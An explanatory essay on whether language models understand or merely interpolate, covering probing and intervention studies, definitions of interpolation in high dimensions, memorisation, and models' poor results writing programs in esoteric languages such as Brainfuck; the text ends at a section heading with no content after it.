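# Do language models understand, or interpolate from patterns? The debate over what they represent

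## What exactly is in dispute?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People use products built on language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write essays, answer questions and program computers. Researchers disagree about what these models have learned. Some hold that a model learns what answers and programs usually look like but not what they mean. Others hold that a model with enough training comes to represent the things its texts describe, and that this is a kind of understanding. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), reports that about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey thought a model could gain some real understanding of language from text alone.

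Language models' uneven performance keeps the dispute going. The same model may solve a problem that defeats most people and then fail at something a child can do. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) writes that some people are sure that nothing could do the first without understanding, while others are sure that nothing with any understanding could fail at the second. He thinks the two camps largely talk past each other because they share no account of what understanding is.

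### How a model learns to predict

Before training, a program splits a very large collection of text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Training then repeats one step an enormous number of times. The network receives a stretch of real text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training program computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is about 0.69 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The program then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it computes, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller.

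Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that initial training produces an approximation to the probabilities of language given its context, not a table of stored replies. Developers usually then train the model on sample instructions with good answers and on human ratings of its output, which changes the same weights. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use. To write a sentence, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

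A language model turns text into probabilities through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer takes in lists of numbers, combines them using the weights and passes new lists on. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model whose weights anyone can download, has 32 layers, and each produces a list of 4,096 numbers for every token of the text. Activations change with every input, so if a model keeps track of anything as it processes text, researchers would expect to find it there.

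### Why a good prediction score leaves the question open

A network can lower its penalty in very different ways, one of which is counting. If "dog" follows "The best pet is a" more often than "cat" does, a system with good records of such sequences will predict well without anything we would call knowledge of pets. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe this deflationary picture before arguing against it. They compare it with "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that passes for intelligent by looking up replies in a gigantic table of inputs. They answer that we can learn little from the training task about how a network performs it. So neither the fact that a network was trained on prediction nor the fact that it predicts well shows whether it is merely counting or doing something deeper.

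Networks that behave identically can have very different internals. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with two networks that draw the same picture of a skull by computing a colour for each point of the image. One came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other from the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce an error. The parts of the first network had nearly separate roles, while in the second the pieces of a single regularity were scattered and mixed with others. These are toy networks that each produce a single image, so they aren't direct evidence about language models.

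A model can also predict text better than people do without understanding it better. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) reports that people, even after an hour or two of practice, predicted the next token worse than GPT-2-small, a model with 117 million weights that writes worse than they do. A writer needs only one sensible continuation, whereas the model must spread its probabilities over all the plausible ones, including details that don't affect whether the text makes sense.

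### The two arguments

Here, a representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses as information about it. A concept is a representation of a kind, property or operation that the system can apply across many cases and forms of expression. The dispute is partly about whether any particular state inside a language model qualifies as either.

The sceptical argument runs as follows.

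1. A model has seen only a few examples of some domain, such as a little-used programming language.
2. From these it has learned their typical form: the usual parts in the usual order.
3. It has no concept of what the form stands for. In the case of code, it has no concept of what the instructions do when the program runs.
4. So its output in that domain looks plausible, and is right only by luck or because it happens to lie close to an example from training.

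François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning puzzles, gave a general version of the interpolation view in a February 2024 post that Simon Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog. He called language models "a big curve fit to a very large dataset" that work by memorisation and interpolation, or filling in between known cases. He granted that this is very useful for known tasks, as long as they don't require adapting to anything new. Programmers tend to put the point more bluntly. One who works in Elixir, a language designed for running many processes at once, complained on a forum that models imitate understanding by averaging all the concurrent code in their training data, and that the result is noise wherever the average doesn't fit.

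Few people would contest the first two premises for a domain that really is rare, so the argument depends mainly on the third. People usually support it by pointing to failures, such as models' low scores in unfamiliar programming languages. But failure can have other causes. One forum commenter replied to such a result that he would probably score about the same, and asked whether that proved he too relied on memorised training data. (Another answered that some people do write whole programs in these languages.) Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network may hold a general principle in disconnected pieces and apply it only in some areas. Where examples are few, it would then interpolate without using a principle that it does use elsewhere. For large language models this is a hypothesis, but if it is right, the third premise is too simple, because the network has part of the concept but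 cannot apply it in the rare domain.

The opposing argument starts from the well-covered cases.

1. Predicting text well across a great many different cases favours a network that represents whatever produced the text.
2. Researchers have found such representations in trained models.
3. These representations do the work that understanding does: they let the system connect different descriptions of one thing and deal with cases it has not met.
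4. So models have some understanding, at least where such representations exist.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, stated a strong form of the first premise when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind that token. The premise also has a more careful, mathematical version. Suppose a source prints 0, then 1, then the result of a coin flip, and repeats this cycle forever. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 0 1 knows that a coin flip comes next. An observer who sees 1 0 cannot tell whether that 0 was the coin flip, in which case a 0 follows, or the fixed 0, in which case a 1 follows. Both observers should give even odds on the next token, but their predictions for the token after that differ. The first expects a 0 with certainty, while the second will expect either a certain 1 or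 a coin flip, depending on what has just appeared. To keep predicting well, an observer therefore has to track where in its cycle the source might be, not just the odds for the next token. Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, call the observer's probabilities over these hidden positions a belief state.

A stronger word than "favours" would make the premise false, though. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) contains a proof that, for some sources, a standard next-token predictor can make its predictions from an internal state that is not a belief state. Such a network has the whole preceding text available at every step, so it doesn't need to carry a full summary forward. Sutskever's "means" is therefore too strong, and the opposing argument needs its second premise, which only experiments can supply.

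### Four questions that people run together

Much of the dispute comes from confusing four questions: whether the model succeeds at a task, what its activations encode, whether the encoded states are about the world, and whether having them amounts to understanding. Van Duijn and colleagues use a story that psychologists tell children, which helps keep these questions separate. Maxi's chocolate is in the blue cupboard, and while he is out, somebody moves it to the green one. The task is to say where Maxi will look for it.

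A model that answers "blue" has succeeded, but it could have done so either by keeping track of what Maxi believes or by having met the test and its solution in training. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, since a badly worded question can trip up a system (or a child) that has it. It also matters whether the model is tested alone or with tools. Lin cites a system that gave a language model access to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Forum users raise the same issue when they argue over whether it is cheating for a model that fails in an obscure programming language to write itself a translator from Python.

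Researchers use probes to find out what the activations encode. A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen property from another network's activations. If it predicts the property correctly on inputs it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about that property. In Maxi's case, researchers would probe for where he thinks the chocolate is and, separately, for where it actually is. Van Duijn and colleagues describe such an experiment on two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, in which probes recovered the character's belief and the true state of affairs separately. They caution that a powerful probe may compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the network, and that a network may carry information it never uses.

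Researchers can use interventions to test whether a network uses the information a probe finds. In an intervention, they deliberately change the network's activations while it processes an input. If the output then changes as they predicted, they have evidence that the network uses the information they altered. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, used both probes and interventions on sources of the same general kind as the coin-flip cycle. They gave six openly available models strings of 20,000 letters from 40 such sources, without describing how the strings were generated. Simple probes recovered the belief state with a fit that peaked between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect, but failed when the researchers shuffled the belief states. Overwriting the belief state with an unrelated one made predictions much worse, while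 interventions that kept the right belief in place left them about as good as before.

The models' accuracy could not have shown this, because on four representative sources Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as a rule that uses only the last four to eleven tokens. Balcells and colleagues chose sources that the models predict well, so the result describes what happens when prediction succeeds but does not show how often it succeeds.

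Suppose a model has a state that encodes where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, and the model uses it. The dispute is over whether that state is about a boy and a cupboard or about how stories of this type continue. Beckmann and Queloz argue that any system that compresses text efficiently will contain states that correlate with whatever generated the text, so even a very specific correlation is not enough to make a state *about* anything. For some philosophers, it is enough that the state plays a causal role that explains the system's success. Others require that it have the function of representing its object, and they disagree on whether training can give it that function. Sceptics such as Emily Bender and Alexander Koller hold that text alone never provides the link between words and the world. Freeborn warns against treating a grasp of language and a grasp of the world as one achievement,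 because they require different evidence.

The last question is whether all this counts as understanding, and people often answer it by answering one of the other questions instead. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), a thesis, observes that research on language processing has largely studied understanding as the ability to perform tasks believed to require it, which reduces the question to whether models succeed at those tasks. In 2023 Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, inferred understanding from what a model encodes. He took an experiment in which a model's activations encoded the position on an Othello board as compelling evidence that language models build models of the world, and concluded that "to some extent" they understand it. He also acknowledged, in the passage that *Beyond World Models* (2025) reprints, that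 there is no agreed scientific test of understanding.

People could agree entirely about what a model represents and still disagree about whether it understands. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, imagines two systems with the same accurate map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes. Both answer every question about that map correctly. Both then receive reports about which of the fifteen possible connections exist in a different environment, and only one can draw a new map from them. No test on the old map would have revealed this difference. This matters for the sceptical argument because a model that writes good Python but fails in a language it has hardly seen may lack the ability to learn a new language from a few examples, and that failure is weak evidence about what it grasps of Python. Whether the ability to learn from scratch is part of understanding depends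 on one's theory of understanding.

Consciousness is a separate question that neither argument settles. Van Duijn and colleagues explain it in the usual way, as there being something it is like to be the system. A system might track a character's beliefs or find its way through a maze without feeling anything, and many animals that do poorly on tests of reasoning about other minds plausibly do feel. Lin holds that current models have functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but not conscious experience. One can accept or reject either claim independently of the other, because neither argument has a premise about experience.

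## What does it mean to say that a model interpolates?

To interpolate is to estimate an unknown value from known values on either side of it. Someone who knows the temperature at noon and at two o'clock can interpolate a value for one o'clock, but must extrapolate to get one for midnight. When Chollet says that language models work by interpolation, many readers take him to mean that the models fill in the gaps between their training examples without finding the rule behind them. With a single input, such as the time of day, it is clear which cases lie between the known ones. A language model works with thousands of numbers at once, so what counts as "between" depends on the definition, and on the strictest definition modern networks hardly ever interpolate.

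### The strict definition

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, treat each input as a point in a space with one dimension for every number in the input. A prediction counts as interpolation if the new point lies in the convex hull of the training points, and as extrapolation if it lies outside. The convex hull of the points x₁, …, x_N is the set of all their weighted averages

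λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λ_N x_N,

where no weight λ is negative and the weights add up to 1. For two points, this is the line segment between them. For many points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

A new point becomes less likely to land in the hull as the number of dimensions grows. Ruis (2021) illustrates this in a blog post that shares the paper's title. Suppose the training points are the corners of a square one unit wide, in the middle of a square three units wide. A new point that is equally likely to fall anywhere in the large square lands in the small one with probability 1/9. For cubes the probability is 1/27. In 100 dimensions it is 1/3¹⁰⁰, or about one in 5 × 10⁴⁷, even though the corners of the inner cube now provide about 10³⁰ training points. Ruis also repeated the paper's simulation with points drawn from a bell curve. In two dimensions,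 about 10 training points gave a new point an even chance of landing in the hull, while in seven dimensions it took about 250.

Balestriero and colleagues give a general formula for points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. They state that as d grows, the probability that a new point lies in the hull goes to 0 if the number of training points is below 2^(d/2)/d, and to 1 if it is above. For d = 100, the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 1.1 × 10¹³.

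The first half of that statement is right, but the second is wrong, and correcting it strengthens the paper's case. The paper credits the result to *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* (Bárány and Füredi, 1988), which instead estimates how many points we can draw before at least one falls inside the hull of the others. That number is near 2^(d/2), up to a factor of a power of d. But among trillions of points, one may fall inside even when the chance for any particular point is minute. A new point is *likely* to fall inside only if the hull fills most of the ball. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) cites a proof by Pivovarov that this takes roughly d^(d/2) points, which is 10¹⁰⁰ for d = 100. In a cube it takes about 2.14^d, or 10³³. Both numbers are far larger than any possible training set.

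So if "interpolate" has its strict meaning, the claim that large networks merely interpolate is almost certainly false. But extrapolating is no evidence that a network has found a rule, because a network that mislabels a picture extrapolates just as much as one that labels it correctly. Balestriero and colleagues similarly conclude that this definition is little help in predicting how well a network will do on new cases, and that the field needs better definitions.

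### Interpolation along a curved surface

Chollet uses a different definition. If someone photographs a lamp repeatedly while giving it half a turn, each photograph may contain a million pixel values, but the angle alone determines them all, so the photographs lie along a curve in a space of a million dimensions. Averaging the pixels of two photographs produces a double exposure that resembles no real view of the lamp, while averaging their angles gives the view halfway between. The manifold hypothesis is that many kinds of natural data lie on or near similar curved surfaces, called manifolds, which have far fewer dimensions than the space around them.

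According to Freeborn, Chollet suggested in 2019 that interpolation along such a surface is what matters in many cases. Training unfolds the surface, and once it is flat, the network can handle new examples by simply filling in between neighbouring ones. *Fundamentals of machine learning*, the publisher Manning's overview of a chapter in Chollet's textbook, puts dense coverage of the surface and the quality of the data ahead of any cleverness in the model. If that is right, we should expect models to do worse in a little-used programming language, where a new program has few neighbouring examples.

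Balestriero and colleagues had considered whether low-dimensional data might make interpolation feasible. They drew points from a one-dimensional curve that wound through spaces of two to seven dimensions. The number of points needed for a new one to fall inside their convex hull still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest *flat* space that contained the curve, even though a single number fixed each point's position along it.

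Balestriero and colleagues also looked inside a trained network, in case it had flattened the data. They took random subsets of the 512 activations that ResNet-18, an image network, computes for each picture. With 10 activations, 90% of the ImageNet test pictures fell in the hull of the training pictures. The share dropped to 26% with 20 activations and 1% with 30. Two-dimensional plots of such data can give the opposite impression. The researchers used eight popular methods to plot all the corners of a high-dimensional cube in two dimensions. No corner of the cube lies in the hull of the others, but none of the plots preserved this property.

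These results count against the simplest version of Chollet's view, in which the activations form a flat, low-dimensional space. They don't refute the view he defends, because he measures along the surface, while the convex hull is built from straight lines that can leave it. If N training points fall at random along a curve, the probability that a new one lies between two of them, measured along the curve, is (N − 1)/(N + 1). For 99 points that is 98%, however many dimensions the curve winds through. Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, with most predictions counting as extrapolation by the convex-hull test and as close to interpolation on the manifold.

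Chollet's definition is closer to what people mean when they say that a model only interpolates, but it is much harder to test. Anyone can check whether a point lies in a convex hull. Nobody has a map of the surface on which all Python programs lie, and without one we can describe any success as interpolation on the surface and any failure as a step off it. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, refers to a long history of work in which networks struggled to extrapolate beyond their training set. To learn from such failures, we need an independent reason to think that the test cases lay off the surface. (Chollet's ARC puzzles are one attempt to supply such cases.)

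### The coordinates decide

How well interpolation works depends on the space in which we do it. Suppose we know 2ˣ only at x = 0, 2 and 4, where it is 1, 4 and 16, and we want its value at x = 3. A straight line between 4 and 16 gives 10, and the parabola through all three known points, 1.125x² − 0.75x + 1, gives 8.875, so both are wrong. If we first take logarithms to base 2, the known values become 0, 2 and 4. The straight line between 2 and 4 gives 3, and converting back gives 2³ = 8, which is correct.

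| Method | Value at x = 3 | Value at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the raw values | 10 | 28 |
| Parabola through the raw values | 8.875 | 37 |
| Straight line through the logarithms | 8 | 64 |
| Correct value | 8 | 64 |

All three methods are curve fitting, and all three fit the known data perfectly. At x = 3, between known cases, two of them are wrong. At x = 6, outside the known cases, the line through the logarithms is still right, because the rule is a straight line in those coordinates. A system that had learned to convert its inputs and outputs to logarithms would be interpolating, and it would also have the rule.

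The example leaves out the hard part, finding the right coordinates. We chose logarithms because we knew the answer. A network has to find its coordinates through training, and three data points would not be enough to single out logarithms. It is also hard to tell from nearby cases whether the network has found the right ones. The parabola, for example, is off by less than 1 at x = 3 but by 27 at x = 6.

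### Curve fitting with straight pieces

The description of networks as curve fitters has an exact version. In many networks each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes on the result if it is positive, or 0 if it is not. Mathematicians write this last operation as max(0, z). Its graph is two straight lines that meet at a kink. As long as an input changes too little to switch any unit on or off, the output changes along a straight line. The units therefore divide the space of inputs into regions with flat sides, and within each region k the network computes

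f(x) = A_k x + b_k,

where the weights determine A_k and b_k. The whole function is a patchwork of flat pieces joined at their edges, which is a loose form of what mathematicians call a spline. A network with two such units can produce the straight-line method from the table:

f(x) = 1 + 1.5·max(0, x) + 4.5·max(0, x − 2).

This gives 1, 4 and 16 at the three known points, 10 at x = 3 and 28 at x = 6. With more units, and so more kinks, the network could approximate 2ˣ as closely as we like between 0 and 4. Past the last kink, it would still continue in a straight line while 2ˣ curved away from it.

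Freeborn accepts the spline view and says that, taken literally, it makes neural networks "sophisticated curve fitters". (Language models don't fit it exactly, since they also multiply activations by one another.) But the view describes every function that a spline network can compute, including those that follow a rule exactly. For example, the identity function returns whatever number it is given, and two units compute it without error for every number: max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x. So we can't rule out that a network follows a rule just because it is a spline, and we have to find out which spline training produced.

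Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, tested this with the identity function. Freeborn recounts that Marcus (2018) trained a three-layer network on a small set of even numbers, where the correct output was the same as the input. The network did well on other even numbers nearby but gave nonsensical answers for odd ones. Marcus concluded that it could interpolate among numbers like those in its training set, but not go beyond them.

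This looks strange on the number line, because 7 lies between 6 and 8. It's easy to explain if the network receives each number as a row of binary digits. Every even number in binary ends in 0, so the convex hull of the even numbers contains no point whose last digit is 1, and 7 lies outside it. The last input is 0 throughout training, so the weights attached to it never affect the output and training never adjusts them. The network did not learn the identity function, which a person would almost certainly choose, but the training examples fit another rule equally well: copy every digit except the last, and write 0 there.

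The test shows that a network can fail to learn a simple rule from examples that suggest it to us, even when the network is able to express that rule. This supports the sceptics, but the network was small and had very little training data, and the result doesn't show which rules a language model learns from trillions of words.

### Memorising and compressing

Sceptics sometimes make a stronger charge than interpolation, which is that a model has stored its training data and looks up the answers. Freeborn defines memorisation by the length of descriptions. Let D be the data and H a hypothesis about them. Write L(D) for the number of bits it takes to list the data outright, L(H) for the number it takes to state the hypothesis, and L(D | H) for the number it takes to fill in whatever the hypothesis leaves open. The hypothesis compresses the data if

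L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

A list of the first hundred powers of two, written in binary, takes 5,050 bits. The Python rule `2**x` gives every number in the list exactly and takes 32 bits, not counting the bits needed to describe Python itself. The rule compresses the list more than a hundredfold. A system that only memorises achieves no compression, and its description has to grow with every new example.

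With few examples, listing them takes fewer bits than storing the rule. The three values 1, 4 and 16 take only 9 bits to list, while the rule takes 32. By this measure, it is sensible to store a handful of examples whether or not there is a rule behind them. For the same reason, a few programs in a rare language may not justify the bits needed to store a new concept such as a loop. But if the system already has that concept from Python, it only has to add how the rare language writes it, which takes few bits.

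Compression comes in degrees. Freeborn trained a network with 697 weights on 262,144 points sampled from a landscape with a peak and a crater, and the network approximated the landscape with small flat pieces. It had compressed the points into far fewer numbers, so it had not simply memorised them. But Freeborn had generated the points from a one-line formula, which is a much shorter description than the network's. A system can also compress by using the wrong regularity, for instance by recognising an animal from the usual background in its photographs. Freeborn therefore treats compression as necessary but not sufficient for understanding.

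Researchers used to have good reason to expect large networks to memorise. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for a token with probability p, so the training penalty from the previous section is L(D | H) in a different unit. Training reduces L(D | H), but the penalty does not include L(H). A network with more adjustable weights than training examples could in principle use some of them for each example. Theorists therefore expected that, beyond a certain size, larger networks would do better on their training data but worse on anything new.

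Experiments contradicted this. Freeborn describes how Zhang and colleagues (2017) gave networks training examples with random labels, so there was no rule to find. The networks fitted these labels perfectly, which they could do only by memorising them. Networks of the same design could therefore have memorised the real labels too, but when trained on those they did well on new examples.

Researchers later varied the size of the network and found a pattern called double descent. As the network grows, its error on new data first falls, then rises until the network is just large enough to fit all its training data, and then falls again. Freeborn tentatively suggests that the usual training methods favour simpler solutions among the many that fit. Some small networks start to do well on new data only long after they have fitted the training data perfectly. Researchers call the point of perfect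 fit the "interpolation threshold", but Balestriero and colleagues warn that "interpolation" here means zero error on the training data and has nothing to do with where new inputs lie.

These results showed that large networks do not have to memorise their training data, but language models still memorise some of it. Researchers have extracted word-for-word passages of training text from them, though Freeborn describes this as vanishingly rare relative to the models' overall behaviour. If a particular answer looks memorised, we still have to check whether something close to it was in the training data.

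### What the sceptic has to add

The argument "it interpolates, so it doesn't understand" is invalid as it stands. If "interpolates" refers to the convex hull, the premise is almost certainly false. If it means that the network is a spline or has zero training error, the premise may be true, but it is equally true of networks that have found the rule. With Chollet's definition, the premise is plausible, but the conclusion still doesn't follow, because the network may be interpolating in coordinates that express the rule, as the logarithms did.

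To repair the argument, a sceptic has to say in which space the model interpolates, and give evidence for this other than the failures it is supposed to explain. They then have to show that the coordinates of this space don't capture the rule. They also need the premise that understanding requires the rule, and that a patchwork that succeeds in a wide range of cases isn't enough. People who think understanding comes in degrees will reject this premise, and could accept the rest of the argument while still granting the model some understanding.

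For programs, the first two additions amount to the specific claim that the model fills in between programs that look alike rather than programs that do the same thing. Changing `i < n` to `i <= n` in a loop adds one character and makes the loop run one more time. A loop and a function that calls itself may look very different but compute the same sum. If a model's activations are close together for the first pair of programs and far apart for the second, and the model relies on this when it writes code, that is the evidence the sceptic was missing. The opposite finding would mean that the model interpolates over what programs do, which is hard to distinguish from having a concept of it. A model might also interpolate one way in Python and the other way in a language it has hardly seen.

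## How well do models write programs in languages they have hardly seen?

In December 2025, a user asked Gemini, Google's language model, for a program in the little-used language Brainfuck that would factorise an enormous number. Gemini replied that this was not feasible and offered, among other things, a program to print the number 1000:

`++++++++++[>+++++>+++++>+++++>+++++<<<<-]>-.>-.>-.>-.`

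Brainfuck has only eight commands. They act on a row of memory cells, each of which starts at 0 and holds a number from 0 to 255. A pointer marks the current cell.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `>` | Move the pointer one cell to the right |
| `<` | Move the pointer one cell to the left |
| `+` | Add 1 to the current cell |
| `-` | Subtract 1 from the current cell |
| `.` | Print the character whose code is in the current cell |
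| `,` | Read one character of input into the current cell |
| `[` | If the current cell is 0, jump past the matching `]` |
| `]` | If the current cell is not 0, jump back to the matching `[` |

The ten plus signs in Gemini's program set cell 0 to 10. The loop in square brackets adds 5 to each of the next four cells, goes back to cell 0 and subtracts 1 from it, and repeats until cell 0 reaches 0. After ten passes, each of the four cells contains 50. The rest of the program subtracts 1 from each of these cells in turn and prints the result as a character. The code for the character "1" is 49, so the program prints 1111.

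Gemini's explanation of the code was right even though the code was wrong. It described subtracting 1 from the first of the four cells and 2 from each of the other three, which would leave those three at 48, the code for "0". A program that followed the explanation would have ended with `>-.>--.>--.>--.` and printed 1000.

Sceptics would predict exactly this result. The program has the usual parts in the usual order: a counter, a loop that fills some cells, small corrections and printing. The errors are in the corrections, where the usual form doesn't determine what to write. The other side can reply that the arithmetic in the explanation is correct, which requires knowing what the loop leaves in the cells, and that the missing minus signs are copying errors. A person who explains a calculation correctly and then mistypes it still has the concept.

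Another program in the same reply had more serious errors. It was supposed to print "d" and then "e" (codes 100 and 101). The first part puts 100 in a cell but then subtracts 2 for no apparent reason, so it prints "b". The second part adds 101 to the same cell, which still contains 98, and prints character 199. This looks more like losing track of what is in memory than a copying slip.

### Five deliberately strange languages

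One reply isn't enough to show how often models make such mistakes. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 programming problems in Brainfuck, Befunge-98, Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare. These are esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes or puzzles and hardly ever use for real work. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters that the computer moves across in four directions. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count as commands. Unlambda has no variables, so programmers must build even simple arithmetic by applying functions to other functions. Shakespeare programs look like plays, in which "a big big cat" is the number 4. All five languages can in principle express any program that Python can.

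The problems come in four levels of 20 each, from Easy ones, such as adding two whole numbers, to Extra-Hard ones, such as counting how many pairs in a list are out of order. A program counted as a solution only if it gave exactly the right output on all six tests.

The models were GPT-5.4 on its highest reasoning setting, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Sharma and Chopra tried five ways of prompting them. In the simplest, a model received documentation for the language and a description of the problem, and had to write the program in one go. In another, it also received three solved examples. The remaining three methods let it revise its program up to five times after seeing what happened when the program ran. (One of these added a second copy of the model as a critic, and another split the work between a planner, a coder and a critic.)

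| Language | GitHub projects tagged with its name | Best score by any model and method |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in Python and all 80 in JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved any problem above the Easy level by any method. The best result was in Befunge-98, where GPT-5.4 solved nine of the 80 problems (11.2%) with the help of feedback. Across all five esoteric languages, GPT-5.4 with feedback solved 17 of 400 problems, or about 4%, which is close to the 3.8% that the first version of *EsoLang-Bench* reported for its best model. With eight tries at each problem, GPT-5.4 improved only from 5.0% to 8.8% in Befunge-98 and still solved nothing above the Easy level.

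The solved examples barely helped either. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, while the gap between Python and the best esoteric score was 89 points. The gain calculated from their results table is even smaller, a quarter of a point: 26 solutions in 2,000 attempts without examples and 31 with them. If models had learned the rules of these languages from documentation and examples, we would expect a much larger gain.

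The three examples in the prompt for each language are also among the 80 test problems, so a model could have scored 3.8% by copying them. In 20 of the 25 combinations of model and language, the score was lower than that. Either the researchers withheld an example when it was also the test problem, which the paper doesn't mention, or the models failed to copy a working program from their prompt. If the models failed to copy it, the scores reflect some obstacle other than ignorance of the language.

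### The right shape and the wrong program

Sharma and Chopra sorted GPT-5.4's failures into three kinds. In a compile error, the interpreter, the program that runs the code, rejects the code before running any of it. In a runtime error, the code crashes partway through. In a logic error, the code runs to the end but gives the wrong output.

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, compile errors made up 15–20% and logic errors 35–60%. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70–100% of attempts failed before they started to run, and there were almost no logic errors. Sharma and Chopra conclude that when data is scarce, models can write code that runs but can't make it do the right thing, and when data is scarcer still, they can't write valid code. In Shakespeare, for instance, they let characters speak before entering the stage.

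Sharma and Chopra add that in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 the model typically recognises the "algorithmic shape" of the solution but mistranslates it into the language's few commands. It may leave Brainfuck's pointer one cell away from the right place, or send Befunge's execution the wrong way at a branch. The other models made similar mistakes, and in an appendix Sharma and Chopra say of Brainfuck that models "can learn syntax but not semantics". This is the sceptics' claim almost word for word, and Gemini's program that prints 1111 fits the description well.

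However, the shift from logic errors to compile errors is weaker evidence than it looks. It may mostly reflect how easily each language rejects a program, rather than how much of the language the model has learned. Brainfuck has hardly any syntax to learn. Its interpreter ignores every character except the eight commands and rejects a program only if its brackets don't match, so almost any English sentence is a valid Brainfuck program. Befunge-98 also rejects few programs, while Shakespeare and Unlambda have strict grammars.

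The project counts don't support scarcity as the explanation either. Sharma and Chopra place Befunge-98 with the better-covered languages and Whitespace with the rarer ones, but by their own count Befunge-98 has fewer projects than Whitespace (86 against 125). Models did best in Befunge-98, even though it also has far fewer projects than Brainfuck. These counts are rough, because tagging a project is optional, but they are the paper's main measure of scarcity.

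The label "logic error" also covers a wide range of mistakes, from one missing minus sign to complete nonsense. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that their categories are coarse, and they don't report how often the failed programs had the right overall structure. The observation that matters most for the debate comes from reading failed programs rather than counting them.

The zero in Whitespace may reflect a failure to follow the output format, which is a different problem from not knowing what the commands do. Sharma and Chopra report that models added English introductions and other visible text even when told to output only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and that the interpreter rejected the first visible character. Elsewhere the paper says that Whitespace ignores visible characters, which is how the language normally works. Even then, an English introduction would probably ruin the program,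 because the spaces between its words count as commands.

### Are the languages too rare or too hard?

The inventors of these languages made them difficult on purpose, so models may fail for reasons other than a lack of data. This weakens the failures as evidence for the sceptical argument that models succeed only near their training examples. A problem with the same description can take far more work to solve in one of these languages than in Python. Adding two whole numbers takes one line of Python. In Brainfuck, the program has to read each number one character at a time, deal with minus signs, carry digits from one cell to the next and turn the result back into characters. One Brainfuck solution to this Easy problem is 24,500 characters long.

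*EsoLang-Bench* names exotic syntax as the more important source of difficulty when describing the benchmark's design. In an appendix, however, it argues that the difficulty comes from the lack of data, because AI systems can do much harder things. Its examples are AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and AlphaEvolve, which found a faster way to multiply certain matrices than anyone had found in 56 years.

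This comparison isn't very convincing. Those systems could generate many candidates and check them automatically, whereas GPT-5.4 had only one attempt at its Brainfuck program, or a few revisions. Keeping track of dozens of unnamed cells over thousands of characters is also hard in a different way, since it takes little mathematical insight but a great deal of accuracy. The appendix itself cites a study in which models' scores at recognising a type of function fell from about 1.0 to about 0.2 as the researchers nested more operations inside one another. Sharma and Chopra stress that this decline was gradual, but it also shows that models can fail a task merely because it has many steps.

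Sharma and Chopra's comparison with Rust is better, since Rust is a practical language with less training data than Python, and models write it well. But Rust has more training data than Brainfuck and is also much easier to use. To separate the effects of training data and difficulty, we would need a rare language that is easy, or a common one that is as awkward as Brainfuck. Sharma and Chopra suggest inventing a small language and varying how much of it a model sees in training. They concede that without such an experiment they can't fully establish the cause.

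The test conditions may also have lowered the scores. Responses were limited to 32,000 tokens each. Sharma and Chopra say that even long programs fit comfortably, but a model's reasoning usually counts towards such a limit, and if it did here, a solution of 24,500 characters would have left less room for reasoning. The models also had no tools and got at most five rounds of feedback. One of the researchers wrote solutions to most of the problems from the same documentation, which shows that it can be done, but he had an interpreter to check his work.

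Some of that feedback may have been wrong. In what the paper describes as a real run, the program `,>,[<+>-]<.` receives the input "5 7" and outputs the character with code 60. Under Brainfuck's rules, the program should read the "5" and the space after it, add their codes, 53 and 32, and print character 85, the letter U.

*EsoLang-Bench* has no human baseline, and Sharma and Chopra explicitly make no claim about how a typical programmer would do. Models do much worse in these languages than in Python, but most programmers probably would too. We can't tell from the scores whether models do worse than a person could with the same documentation and no way to run the code.

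### The same problems with an interpreter

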